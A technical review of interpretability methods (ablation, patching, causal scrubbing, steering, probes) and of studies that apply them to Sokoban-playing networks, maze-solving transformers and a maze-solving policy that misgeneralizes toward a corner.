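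$$h_S \leftarrow 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_S \leftarrow \bar h_S.$$

Ablation replaces the activations at a site with zero or with their average across inputs, to test whether the behavior needs anything the site carries. Zero can be far outside a channel's usual range, as it is for a channel that normally stays between 5 and 7. Using the average keeps the site at its usual level and removes only what varies from input to input. Both versions remove all of that varying information at once, so if a channel carries both the cheese's position and the layout of the walls, the agent may fail because it lost either one.

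**Patching.** The experimenter runs the network on a second input $o'$, the source run, saves its activations, and copies those at the site into the base run:

$$h_S(o) \leftarrow h_S(o').$$

This tests whether the site carries whatever differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A source run on "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. A source run on the Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that store the language. Researchers often report the result as a fraction of the distance between the two runs,

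$$s = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{base}}},$$

where $m$ is the measured outcome. If the score for left minus the score for right is 4 with the cheese on the left, $-4$ with it on the right, and $-1$ after patching, then $s = (-1-4)/(-4-4) \approx 0.63$.

**Resampling.** Here the source is a random draw from a chosen set of inputs:

$$h_S(o) \leftarrow h_S(o'), \qquad o' \sim D(o).$$

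Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* builds a general test on this edit. A hypothesis about how a network works implies that some activations at a given site are interchangeable, and $D(o)$ is the set of inputs whose activations there should be able to replace those from $o$. Suppose the hypothesis is that a channel carries only which side the cheese is on. The experimenter can then replace the channel's activations with those from any maze with the cheese on the same side, whatever its walls and floor, and the agent should play as well as before. If it plays worse, the channel carried something else that mattered. The test checks whether the details a hypothesis leaves out are irrelevant, so a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every site would pass without explaining anything. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences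 and to a network that checks whether parentheses balance.

**Steering.** The experimenter adds a fixed vector to whatever the site holds:

$$h_S \leftarrow h_S + \alpha v.$$

The steering vector $v$ is usually the difference between activations in two runs, or the weights of a probe, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering tests whether shifting the activations along $v$ changes the behavior predictably. Unlike the other edits, steering keeps the variation that the current input produces at the site.

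### Removing and restoring

An experimenter can patch activations in two directions. She can copy them from a run without the behavior into a run with it. If the behavior breaks, the patched site was necessary for it. She can also copy them from a run with the behavior into a run without it. If the behavior returns, the site was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, and warn that neither result implies the other.

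In their example, part C of a network depends on two earlier parts, A and B. Either C needs both of them (AND) or one is enough (OR).

| Arrangement | Remove A's information from a working run | Restore A's information in a failing run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | Behavior breaks | Behavior stays broken, because B is still wrong |
| C needs A or B | Behavior survives, because B is intact | Behavior returns |

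Removal therefore finds A and B in the AND arrangement and misses both in the OR arrangement, and restoration does the reverse. OR arrangements occur in trained networks. When researchers disabled important parts of a language model, other parts that are normally idle took over the same job. In one case, these backups compensated for about 70 percent of the loss, so removing the original part revealed less than a third of its contribution.

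Restoration can also make a site late in the network look more important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One part copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back, because that output already includes the results of the earlier steps. If only the part that copies "Nobel" is restored, "Prize" does not return, because "Peace" is still missing. In an agent, the extreme case is restoring the action scores. Copying them from another run always restores the action but doesn't show how the agent chose it.

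Researchers use path patching to find the route by which one part of the network influences another. They send the altered activation to only one chosen later part and give the rest of the network the original. Suppose an early channel and a later channel that reads from it both affect the action. The early channel may act entirely through the later one, or it may act directly while the later one only amplifies its effect. Path patching distinguishes these two cases, which give the same results under ordinary patching.

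### Decoding a variable and using it

A linear probe computes a score for each possible value $k$ of a variable by multiplying the activations $h$ by a learned list of weights, $\ell_k = w_k^{\top} h$, and predicts the value with the highest score. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information.

Suppose two channels, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal $+1$ when the cheese is on the left and $-1$ when it is on the right, and the rest of the network computes the left-turn score as $4h_1$, without using $h_2$. A probe that uses only $h_1$, only $h_2$, or half of each will predict the cheese's side perfectly. If an experimenter steers with a probe's weights $w$ by adding $\alpha w$ to the activations, the score rises by $4\alpha$ with the first probe, doesn't change with the second, and rises by $2\alpha$ with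 the third. The probes are equally accurate because the two channels are always equal on ordinary inputs, so their accuracy doesn't show how much steering with each one will change the score.

A probe may also compute the variable instead of reading it from the activations. The side the cheese is on is visible in the picture, so a classifier trained on raw pixels could detect it without the network. Researchers therefore train baseline probes on the observation and measure how much better probes on activations perform.

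The gap between reading activations and predicting behavior also appears in much larger systems. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline to find unexpected behaviors of language models and explain them by editing prompts. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these prompt edits. Agents with interpretability tools that read activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

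### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good play seems to require thinking ahead. Two groups have studied networks that play Sokoban well and share a design called DRC. A DRC network has three recurrent layers, which serve as its memory, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the board square for square. The training was model-free, which means the networks were not given a simulator of the game to search through.

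Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network forms plans. They guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They trained probes on 3000 episodes to predict both facts from the 32 activations at a square. The probes did far better than baselines trained on the observation, and about equally well at all three layers. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

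To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it can push the last box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers steered it by adding the probes' weight vectors to its activations. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. As a control, they added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five probes of each kind.

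| Edited layer | Agent's path: trained probes | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: trained probes | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors outperform the random ones in every comparison, but the random ones do better than one might expect. Their results for the agent's path also vary widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points. At layer 3, an average of 27.8 with that spread means that at least one of the five random vectors succeeded on well over half the levels. Any strong disturbance along the short path can probably divert the agent from it, so part of the effect comes from where the researchers edited, not what they added. With just one random vector, an experimenter could have reported a control rate near zero or a very high one.

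Bush and colleagues also varied the edit and found that success fell when its strength was too low or too high. Editing more squares of the long route helped at low strength and hurt at high strength, which they attribute to activations moving away from those the network normally produces. Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. They suggest that the agent finds its own path mainly by ruling squares out.

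All these edits made the agent play worse, but steering also made it play better in another set of 200 levels. In these levels, a box stands at the mouth of a corridor next to a target, and a second box and target lie at the far end. The agent pushes the near box onto its target, which blocks the corridor. It solves none of the levels unless it is made to stand still for a few steps first, which gives the network time for more computation. Steering with a vector representing "the agent will step into the corridor", or one representing "push this box aside", let the agent solve levels without the extra steps. Damaging a network would hardly ever improve its play, so this test is more convincing.

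It also shows again that decoding alone is not enough to establish causal influence. The probes could read the direction of the next box push almost as well at layer 2 as at any other layer. But in the corridor levels, adding the box vector at layer 2 helped no more than adding a random vector, while adding the vector for the agent's own movement was highly successful. At layer 3, the box vector did much better than the agent vector.

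### Reading the plan off single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network, trained for two billion steps, without using probes. They inspected each of its 96 channels and found that many had a plain meaning. For example, a high value at a square of a "box right" channel means that when a box stands on that square, the agent will push it right. They labeled 59 channels as path channels, which hold the planned moves of boxes and the agent. The other 37 include channels for the next action and for the positions of objects, and 21 whose meaning they could not determine.

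Their removal test erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute its value. The channel could then no longer carry a plan forward in time, but its values stayed closer to normal than with simple zeroing. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the share by 41.3 percent. The difference therefore comes mostly from which channels they erased, not how many.

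Taufeeque and colleagues then set channel values according to the channels' labels, over 10,000 moves, and counted how often this got the agent to take a different, intended action. It worked 86.3 percent of the time for the box channels and 53.2 percent for the agent channels, which matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Edits based on probes had reached 82.5 percent for boxes and 20.7 percent for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, as in the two-channel example above. The gap is wide for the agent's movement, but for the boxes it is about as large as the uncertainty in the figures. Edits to the "next action" channels succeeded about 99 percent of the time, but these channels sit just before the layers that pick the action, so that result is only weak evidence about planning.

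The study then examined the weights to see how the network forms its plan. The network's layers use kernels, small grids of weights that combine the values on neighboring squares. The kernels that link path channels to themselves copy a planned move one square onward, so a route grows forward from a box and backward from a target until the two ends meet. Weaker kernels allow the route to turn. When a route runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger route remains.

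The researchers also tested these steps by intervention. When they zeroed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. When they forced the negative value at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, making this value positive kept the neighboring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 percent of cases for the channels that hold long-term plans and 48.9 percent for the short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues think the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes.

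The agent usually takes the shortest route, either because it compares lengths or because it settles on whichever route connects first. Behavior alone would hardly distinguish these procedures, because plans grow at a roughly constant speed, so in ordinary levels the shorter route also connects first. To separate them, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and one 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter route. This evidence comes from a single level with a starting state built by hand, but it is hard to reconcile with a comparison of lengths.

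Understanding the kernels also led to a successful prediction about weights. On large boards, planned routes fade before they connect, because the network trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Multiplying the relevant kernels by 1.2 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level it had previously failed, but larger factors could leave the plan stuck in loops.

### Adding and removing passages in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on mazes written as text. Each maze is a list of connections between neighboring cells, with a semicolon after every connection, followed by the start and the goal. The network then writes out the path. The mazes have no loops, so only one path is correct. The researchers examined two networks, nicknamed Stan, which solved 96.6 percent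 of mazes, and Terry, which solved 94.3 percent.

To find where to intervene, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. In Terry, a single feature almost perfectly indicated whether a particular connection was in the maze. Stan used two features together, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections. Earlier researchers had decoded connections with linear probes but failed to change behavior by editing activations along the probes' directions. Stan's use of two features may explain why, since such an edit in a network like Stan would also disturb the shared feature.

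For each connection, the researchers edited a feature in 200 mazes. They switched it on by setting it to the highest value it had reached in a small sample, or off by setting it to zero. An edit succeeded if the network then wrote the path that would be correct with the connection added or removed. As a control, they passed the activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature, and the networks behaved as before.

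Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection exists than on signs that it does not. Another possible explanation is the OR arrangement described above. A single strong signal may be enough to add a connection, but when an edit removes one, the text still lists it, and later layers may recover it from there. Using a fixed value of 10 instead of the highest observed value mostly made the edits less effective, so the size of the feature matters too.

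In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35 percent of cases and removing one never did. The mazes used for the removals listed more connections than any in Stan's training, and Stan could not solve mazes that long even without an edit, so the failed removals do not show that Stan ignores the feature. More surprisingly, the successful additions sometimes led Stan to act coherently on a maze with more connections than it could handle as text, a behavior that an experimenter could not have produced by editing the input.

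### From moving the action to explaining it

A successful edit shows that a particular change at one site affects the action in a particular way, starting from the base runs tested. We need several further results to conclude that the network normally uses that site to choose its actions, and the most important concern what happens in the network without edits.

If a channel carries the planned route, changing the surroundings should change the channel before it changes the behavior. Bush and colleagues tested this by adding a wall mid-episode across a route the agent had planned. In the examples they present, the decoded plan switched to a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some examples but not in others, so the agent does not always detect a better route.

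The site must also be necessary in ordinary play, and only removing it can show that. Taufeeque and colleagues have evidence from removal for their path channels as a group. In the maze transformers, removal was the weaker edit, so the evidence that the features are necessary is weaker than the evidence that they can steer the agent.

The experimenter should write in values that occur at the site in normal use, because a network may respond to unusual values through connections that are normally inactive. The effect must also hold beyond the examples that suggested it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends accepting an account of how part of a network works only if patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and all these results hold on new examples. It also recommends patching in unrelated activations as a control. Taufeeque and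 colleagues also looked for the same structure in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and found similar path channels and kernels in all four.

Even so, their account doesn't explain what makes the network leave one box half-pushed and switch to another. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape also sometimes changes which plan the network picks, and the mechanism they describe doesn't predict these changes.

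## One maze-solving network studied in both ways

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, ran input interventions and activation interventions on the same trained agent. The agent moves a mouse through a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner, and the researchers wanted to know what determines which it does. An earlier blog post with the same title, by Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023), describes the project's first experiments, some of which the paper leaves out.

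### The network and its mazes

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze-solving networks for their work on goal misgeneralization. For network $n$, the maze generator put the cheese on a random free square among the top-right $n \times n$ squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with $n = 5$, which has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. These layers apply kernels, as in the Sokoban networks, so each value depends only on a small neighborhood in the previous layer. The network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode.

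A maze can be up to 25 squares wide, and walls pad smaller ones to that size. The network takes a small color picture of the whole maze as input and outputs a move up, down, left or right, or no move. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route connects any two open squares.

The network has no memory, and within one maze only the mouse's position changes from step to step. An experimenter can therefore put the mouse on every free square in turn, run one forward pass for each, and obtain the agent's complete policy for that maze. The researchers drew it as a map with an arrow on each square, whose horizontal and vertical parts are

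$$P(\text{right}) - P(\text{left}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down}).$$

Comparing two such maps shows at a glance the effect of changing the picture or the activations. The arrows lose some information, because an arrow has no length both when the mouse is equally likely to go left or right and when it is certain to stay put.

The mouse doesn't always end up at the cheese or the corner. In seed 0 (mazes are named here by the seed that generates them), it often settles well below the top-right corner. Its tendency to head for the corner is also harder to explain than the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right, which earned full reward in training. The cheese could be on any free square in the 5-by-5 region during training, so a mouse that walked to the corner and stopped would often have earned nothing. The tendency survived training anyway, probably because heading toward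 the corner was a good start in nearly every maze.

### Which mazes send the mouse to the cheese

The choice between the cheese and the top-right corner happens at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square, where the two routes diverge. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

The researchers drew 10,000 mazes at random and ran the agent once in each. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the 5-by-5 training region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so a forecaster who always answers "cheese" is right 71.4 percent of the time. To do better, the researchers measured eleven features of each maze. Ten were distances between landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner, each measured both in steps along the corridors and in a straight line. The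 eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the grid. They then fitted a logistic regression,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{cheese})}{1 - P(\text{cheese})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k ,$$

where the $x$s are features and the $\beta$s are fitted weights. A penalty on large weights pushes those of unhelpful features toward zero. The researchers always measured accuracy on mazes they had held back from the fitting.

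Six of the eleven features beat the baseline on their own, and the best of them reached 77.5 percent. Three features together reached 82.4 percent:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

All three distances have negative weights, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when they are larger. The regression makes about 38 percent fewer mistakes than the baseline. No set of features could predict every outcome, because the agent samples its actions at random and the researchers ran it only once per maze.

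Mini and colleagues conclude from this that the network pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. The regression is good evidence that the outcome isn't random, but much weaker evidence about which features of the maze affect it.

### Why the regression can't say which distance matters

In randomly generated mazes, cheese that is far away in a straight line is usually also many steps away. Across the mazes with decision squares, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. When features rise and fall together like this, which statisticians call collinearity, a regression can shift weight from one to the other and predict almost equally well. The variance inflation factor measures how bad the problem is:

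$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2},$$

where $R^2$ is the share of one feature's variation that the other features predict. For a pair with a correlation of 0.886, $R^2$ is about 0.785 and the factor is about 4.65, so the fitted weight has about 2.2 times the standard error it would have if the features were unrelated. Mini and colleagues treat anything above 4 as a warning. With all six predictive features in the regression, two of the factors are about 108, because the distance to the corner square and the distance to the corner region are nearly the same number.

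Considered alone, a longer walking distance between the cheese and the corner goes with less cheese-seeking. But in the regression with all six features, it gets a weight of +1.142, as if the distance attracted the mouse to the cheese. The researchers therefore kept only the three features whose weights had the same sign in all 2,000 random splits of the data.

A feature's weight can keep the same sign without the feature having its own influence. Leaving out the number of steps lowers accuracy from 82.4 to 81.9 percent, and leaving out the straight-line distance between decision square and cheese lowers it to 81.7, so either feature can substitute for the other. When Turner, Grietzer and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance no longer helped in some of the regressions. The sister networks give more reason to doubt its influence. Over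 13 networks, from $n = 3$ to $n = 15$, the weight on the number of steps is always negative, but the weight on the straight-line distance is zero for three networks and positive for one.

The weight on straight-line distance supports one of the paper's more interesting claims, that seeing the cheese nearby draws the mouse toward it however long the path is. An agent that had learned only to value quick rewards would care only about the number of steps. The paper's claim may be right, but this weight is the least reliable of the three.

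### Two mazes with different walks to the cheese

Mini and colleagues also compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances, but in one of them the walls force a longer walk to the cheese. In that maze, the arrow map shows that the mouse is far less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square.

One such pair is better evidence about path length than the regression over thousands of mazes. The pair includes a maze where the cheese is close by but the path to it is long, which is rare among random mazes. The regression has few such mazes to learn from, so it relies on the assumption that the features' effects are linear and additive.

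The arrow map also provides a better outcome measure than the regression, which predicts whether the mouse reached the cheese. Small chances of a wrong step add up over a long walk, so path length could predict failure without influencing the choice at the fork. The arrow map avoids this problem because it shows the action probabilities at the fork.

The evidence from pairs has its own weaknesses. The researchers built the mazes by hand, expecting the result they got. They describe the effect as reliable but don't report how many pairs they tried or the average size of the change. Rearranging the walls to add steps also adds bends, since the longer corridor has to fit in the same space. Someone repeating the study could use a program to lengthen the route in several hundred mazes and report how much the probability of turning toward the cheese changed in each. Pairs that test straight-line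 distance are harder to construct, and the researchers' few attempts gave mixed results.

The distance between the cheese and the top-right corner has better support as an influence on the mouse's behavior. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour to get the cheese on its way to the corner, and another in which it won't make a two-square detour. In the second maze, the cheese is closer to the mouse's route but farther from the corner. If the mouse responded only to confounding features such as how near the cheese was, it would have done the opposite.

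### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers ran the activation experiments at one site about halfway through the network. The activations there form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for 32,768 values in all. In channel 55, the values are positive around the cheese and negative elsewhere, and when an experimenter moves the cheese in the picture, the positive patch moves with it. The researchers looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that follow the cheese in this way (7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113).

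Turner, Grietzer and colleagues chose the channels by eye, so the list may include some that hardly matter and miss others that carry the cheese's position in a form people don't notice. They also set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese and didn't change the rest of its behavior. With ten other channels carrying similar information, a small effect is about what one would expect, as in the OR arrangement of the previous section.

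### Swapping the channels between mazes

Mini and colleagues then tested whether these eleven channels affect the mouse only by carrying the cheese's position. They used causal scrubbing, replacing the channels' activations in one maze with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place. They also substituted activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which should make the mouse act as if the cheese were in that other location.

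They counted how often the swap changed the most probable action at the decision squares of 200 mazes. In 30 mazes, they also averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square, and as a control they did the same with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| What the swap changed | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest action at the decision square, cheese channels | 11% of mazes | 40% of mazes |
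| Action probabilities over the whole maze, cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Action probabilities over the whole maze, random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

(In the whole-maze rows, the right-hand column comes from mazes chosen without regard to where their cheese was.)

The effects look much larger at decision squares than across the whole maze, partly because most squares lie in corridors where only one direction makes sense, wherever the cheese is. In a maze with 100 free squares, a swap that fully reversed the choice at the fork and did nothing elsewhere would produce an average change of 1 percent. A commenter on the blog post suggested weighting each square by how often the agent visits it, which would reduce this problem. Counting changes in the most likely action can instead overstate small effects, because a shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one from 0.99 to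 0.01.

Dilution can't explain the 0.88 percent. If the eleven channels carried only the cheese's position, a swap that kept the position should have changed almost nothing, and certainly less than a swap of random channels, but it changed more. Mini and colleagues suggest this is because they had picked channels with a large influence on the output, so any small mismatch in them has a larger effect. In an example from Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, swapping channel 55 alone changed the action probabilities by 0.18 percent with the cheese in the same place and 0.31 percent otherwise, while swapping channel 52, which they picked at random, changed them by 0.06 percent in both cases. Even so, the channels must respond to something besides the cheese's position, or the same-place swap would have had no effect. The whole-maze figures therefore support a weaker claim than the one the researchers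 set out to test. The cheese's position is one of the things these channels pass on, and it affects behavior through them, which is not true of the random channels.

The 40 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the most likely action changes when the experimenter moves the real cheese to its location in the other maze. Moving the cheese doesn't always change the correct turn at the fork, and the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. If the action changed 45 percent of the time, the eleven channels would carry nearly all of the cheese's influence at the fork, but if it changed 90 percent of the time, they would carry less than half.

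In the paper's examples, when the cheese in the other maze was near the top-right corner, the mouse went there after the swap. When that cheese was at the bottom right, the mouse mostly ignored it and went to the top right. Real cheese far from the top-right corner has the same weak effect, so the swapped channels seem to influence the mouse much as real cheese does. But the mouse often goes to the top right anyway, so the swaps that send it elsewhere are more convincing evidence.

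### Redirecting the mouse with one number

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation out of 32,768. At every step, they set channel 55 to +5.5 at the grid position corresponding to a chosen place in the maze. The mouse often walked to that place and ignored the real cheese. Channel 55 normally marks the cheese with values of around 0.6, so the edited value is about nine times as large. The researchers chose +5.5 after trying several values in maze 0.

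Turner, Grietzer and colleagues also replaced the whole channel with the same low value everywhere except the target, which got a high value. This redirected the mouse about as well, so the detailed pattern of negative values in the channel seems to matter little. The redirection works best for targets toward the upper right. In a comment under the post, a team member guessed that editing about eleven activations would get the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time, but said nobody had calculated the actual rates.

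To measure redirection properly, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze, targeted each free square in turn, and computed the normalized path probability,

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t},$$

where $s_0, \dots, s_t$ are the squares on the direct route from the start to the target and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse takes the correct step from square $s_i$. It is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so long and short routes are on the same scale.

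In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one value in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. They had tuned the size of both edits. Putting real cheese on each target square, with the activations left alone, made the mouse easier to direct than either edit did. They present this last comparison as colored maps of a maze and give no average for the real cheese.

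These averages aren't success rates. Suppose a route has ten steps, and the mouse takes nine of them correctly with probability 0.95 but takes the one crucial turn with probability 0.01. It will almost never reach the target, yet the normalized path probability is about 0.60. The unedited network also scores well on squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner, so part of the 0.647 isn't due to the edit. To account for this, the researchers divided the edited score by the unedited one. The ratio was above 1 at every distance from that route, so the edit helped throughout, but the scores themselves fell as the targets got farther from the route.

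Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese outside the eleven channels, because real cheese works better than the edit. That is likely, since moving the cheese in the picture can alter all 128 channels. But the edit could also do worse because it imitates cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a small patch of values whose strength differs from channel to channel, whereas the edit puts the same number into one position of each channel. A cleaner test would put real cheese on the target square, save the activations of the eleven channels, and copy them into a run of the same maze without cheese. If real cheese still did better, the difference would have to come from outside those channels.

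### Subtracting the cheese

The team's first steering experiment used a vector covering all 32,768 activations at the same site. Let $A(m, c, p)$ be the activations for a maze with walls $m$, cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $p$, and let $s$ be the starting square. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes at the start:

$$v = A(m, c, s) - A(m, \varnothing, s),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that there is no cheese. The researchers computed it once per maze and subtracted it at every step. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of similar size, which they added as a control, made the mouse's movements incoherent.

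Subtracting the vector at the starting square gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the result there is true by construction. For any other mouse position $p$,

$$A(m,c,p) - v = A(m,\varnothing,p) + \big[ A(m,c,p) - A(m,\varnothing,p) \big] - \big[ A(m,c,s) - A(m,\varnothing,s) \big].$$

The two brackets are what the cheese adds to the activations when the mouse is at $p$ and when it is at the start. If they are equal, subtracting the vector is the same as removing the cheese from the picture. They should be nearly equal if the mouse is far from the cheese both times, because convolutional layers pass information only between neighboring positions, so by the middle of the network the mouse can affect only activations near its position.

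The researchers checked this by comparing the edited network in a maze with cheese to the unedited network in the same maze without it. The arrow maps were practically identical in mazes 0 and 12 but not in maze 7, perhaps because maze 7 is only five squares wide, so the mouse is never far from the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete approximation of what the vector does.

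Other results fit this interpretation. The vector from maze 0 also worked in maze 795, which has different walls but has its cheese in the same place. It had no effect in maze 3. In general, a vector worked in a new maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze, as one would expect if the vector erases cheese at a particular spot in the picture. A vector for a general "desire for cheese" should have worked in any maze.

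Adding the vector made almost no difference to the mouse's choices. This is what we would expect if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a particular spot, since the cheese there was already visible to the network. If the vector represented motivation to get cheese, adding it should have made the mouse go for the cheese more often. An experimenter who had tried only the subtraction might have concluded that the vector controls how much the mouse wants cheese, because a mouse that wants cheese less would behave like one that doesn't see it.

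Turner, who supervised the project, repeated the subtraction on the sister networks and found that it worked on every one that goes out of its way for cheese, though less cleanly on some. He had predicted with 80 percent confidence that it would work on at least 7 of the other 14.

### A vector for the corner

In a separate post, Turner built a vector for the mouse's other destination. He took a maze whose highest reachable square on the right was below the true corner and opened a corridor so that the mouse could get all the way up. Then he subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one, with the mouse at the start in both. (The formula in the main text of the paper has this subtraction the other way around. Its appendix agrees with Turner.)

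Adding the top-right vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner. In maze 0, where the mouse normally settles too low, it now went all the way up. Half the vector had a minor effect in that maze, and the full vector had a strong one. Five times the vector had little further effect, and twenty times made the mouse tend to go down or left all over the maze. In some small mazes, adding the vector changed nothing. Subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away from the corner, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

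The cheese vector works only when subtracted, and the top-right vector works only when added. If the top-right vector simply controlled how much the mouse wants the corner, it would work in both directions. It may instead change what the network registers in the picture, as the cheese vector seems to. Turner built the top-right vector from two pictures that differ only in an open corridor, so adding it might make the network register an open path at that spot. Subtracting it would then have little to remove in a maze without such a corridor.

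One of his transfer results supports the same conclusion. A top-right vector from the small maze 1, added in the much larger maze 60, sent the mouse to the middle of the maze. Small mazes are centered in the image and surrounded by padding, so the top-right corner of a small maze is near the middle of a large one. The vector seems to have encoded a position in the image rather than the idea of a corner. This is a conjecture, which an experimenter could test by opening a corridor elsewhere in the maze and checking whether the resulting vector draws the mouse there.

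### What each experiment contributed

The evidence that the mouse's choice depends on the maze comes from changing or comparing mazes. Activation edits couldn't have revealed that a longer walk makes the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, because nothing in the eleven channels gave a reason to look at path length. Only the regression supports an effect of straight-line closeness, and this is the least secure of the behavioral findings.

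The carrier claim that the cheese's position affects the action partly through eleven particular channels rests on the swaps and the single-value edit. The swaps deserve more weight as evidence about ordinary behavior because they use activations that the network produces on real mazes. The edit to +5.5 is better evidence that the network can be steered through channel 55 than that the cheese ordinarily steers it that way.

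Two conclusions needed both kinds of experiment. The researchers inferred that the eleven channels aren't the whole mechanism by comparing their edits with real cheese placed on the same squares. They could interpret the cheese vector as hiding the cheese because they compared its effect with an actual maze without cheese. The steering result alone is consistent with several interpretations of the vector.

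The paper's broadest conclusion is that the network has several context-dependent goals. This draws on all the evidence above but goes further than any of it. The experiments show two destinations and some of the conditions under which the mouse heads for each. This report later discusses the separate question of whether channel 55 holds something like a belief about the cheese or a motivation to get it.

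### Direction signals in the last layer

The eleven channels are in the middle of the network, and Mini and colleagues didn't explain what later layers do with them. In July 2023 another researcher used the team's software to study the last convolutional layer, whose output goes to the final layers that choose the action. He compared two mazes that differed in a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed greatly between them, and the sum of its values over the grid was high when the route to the cheese led up. Other channels corresponded to other directions, such as channel 73 to "right".

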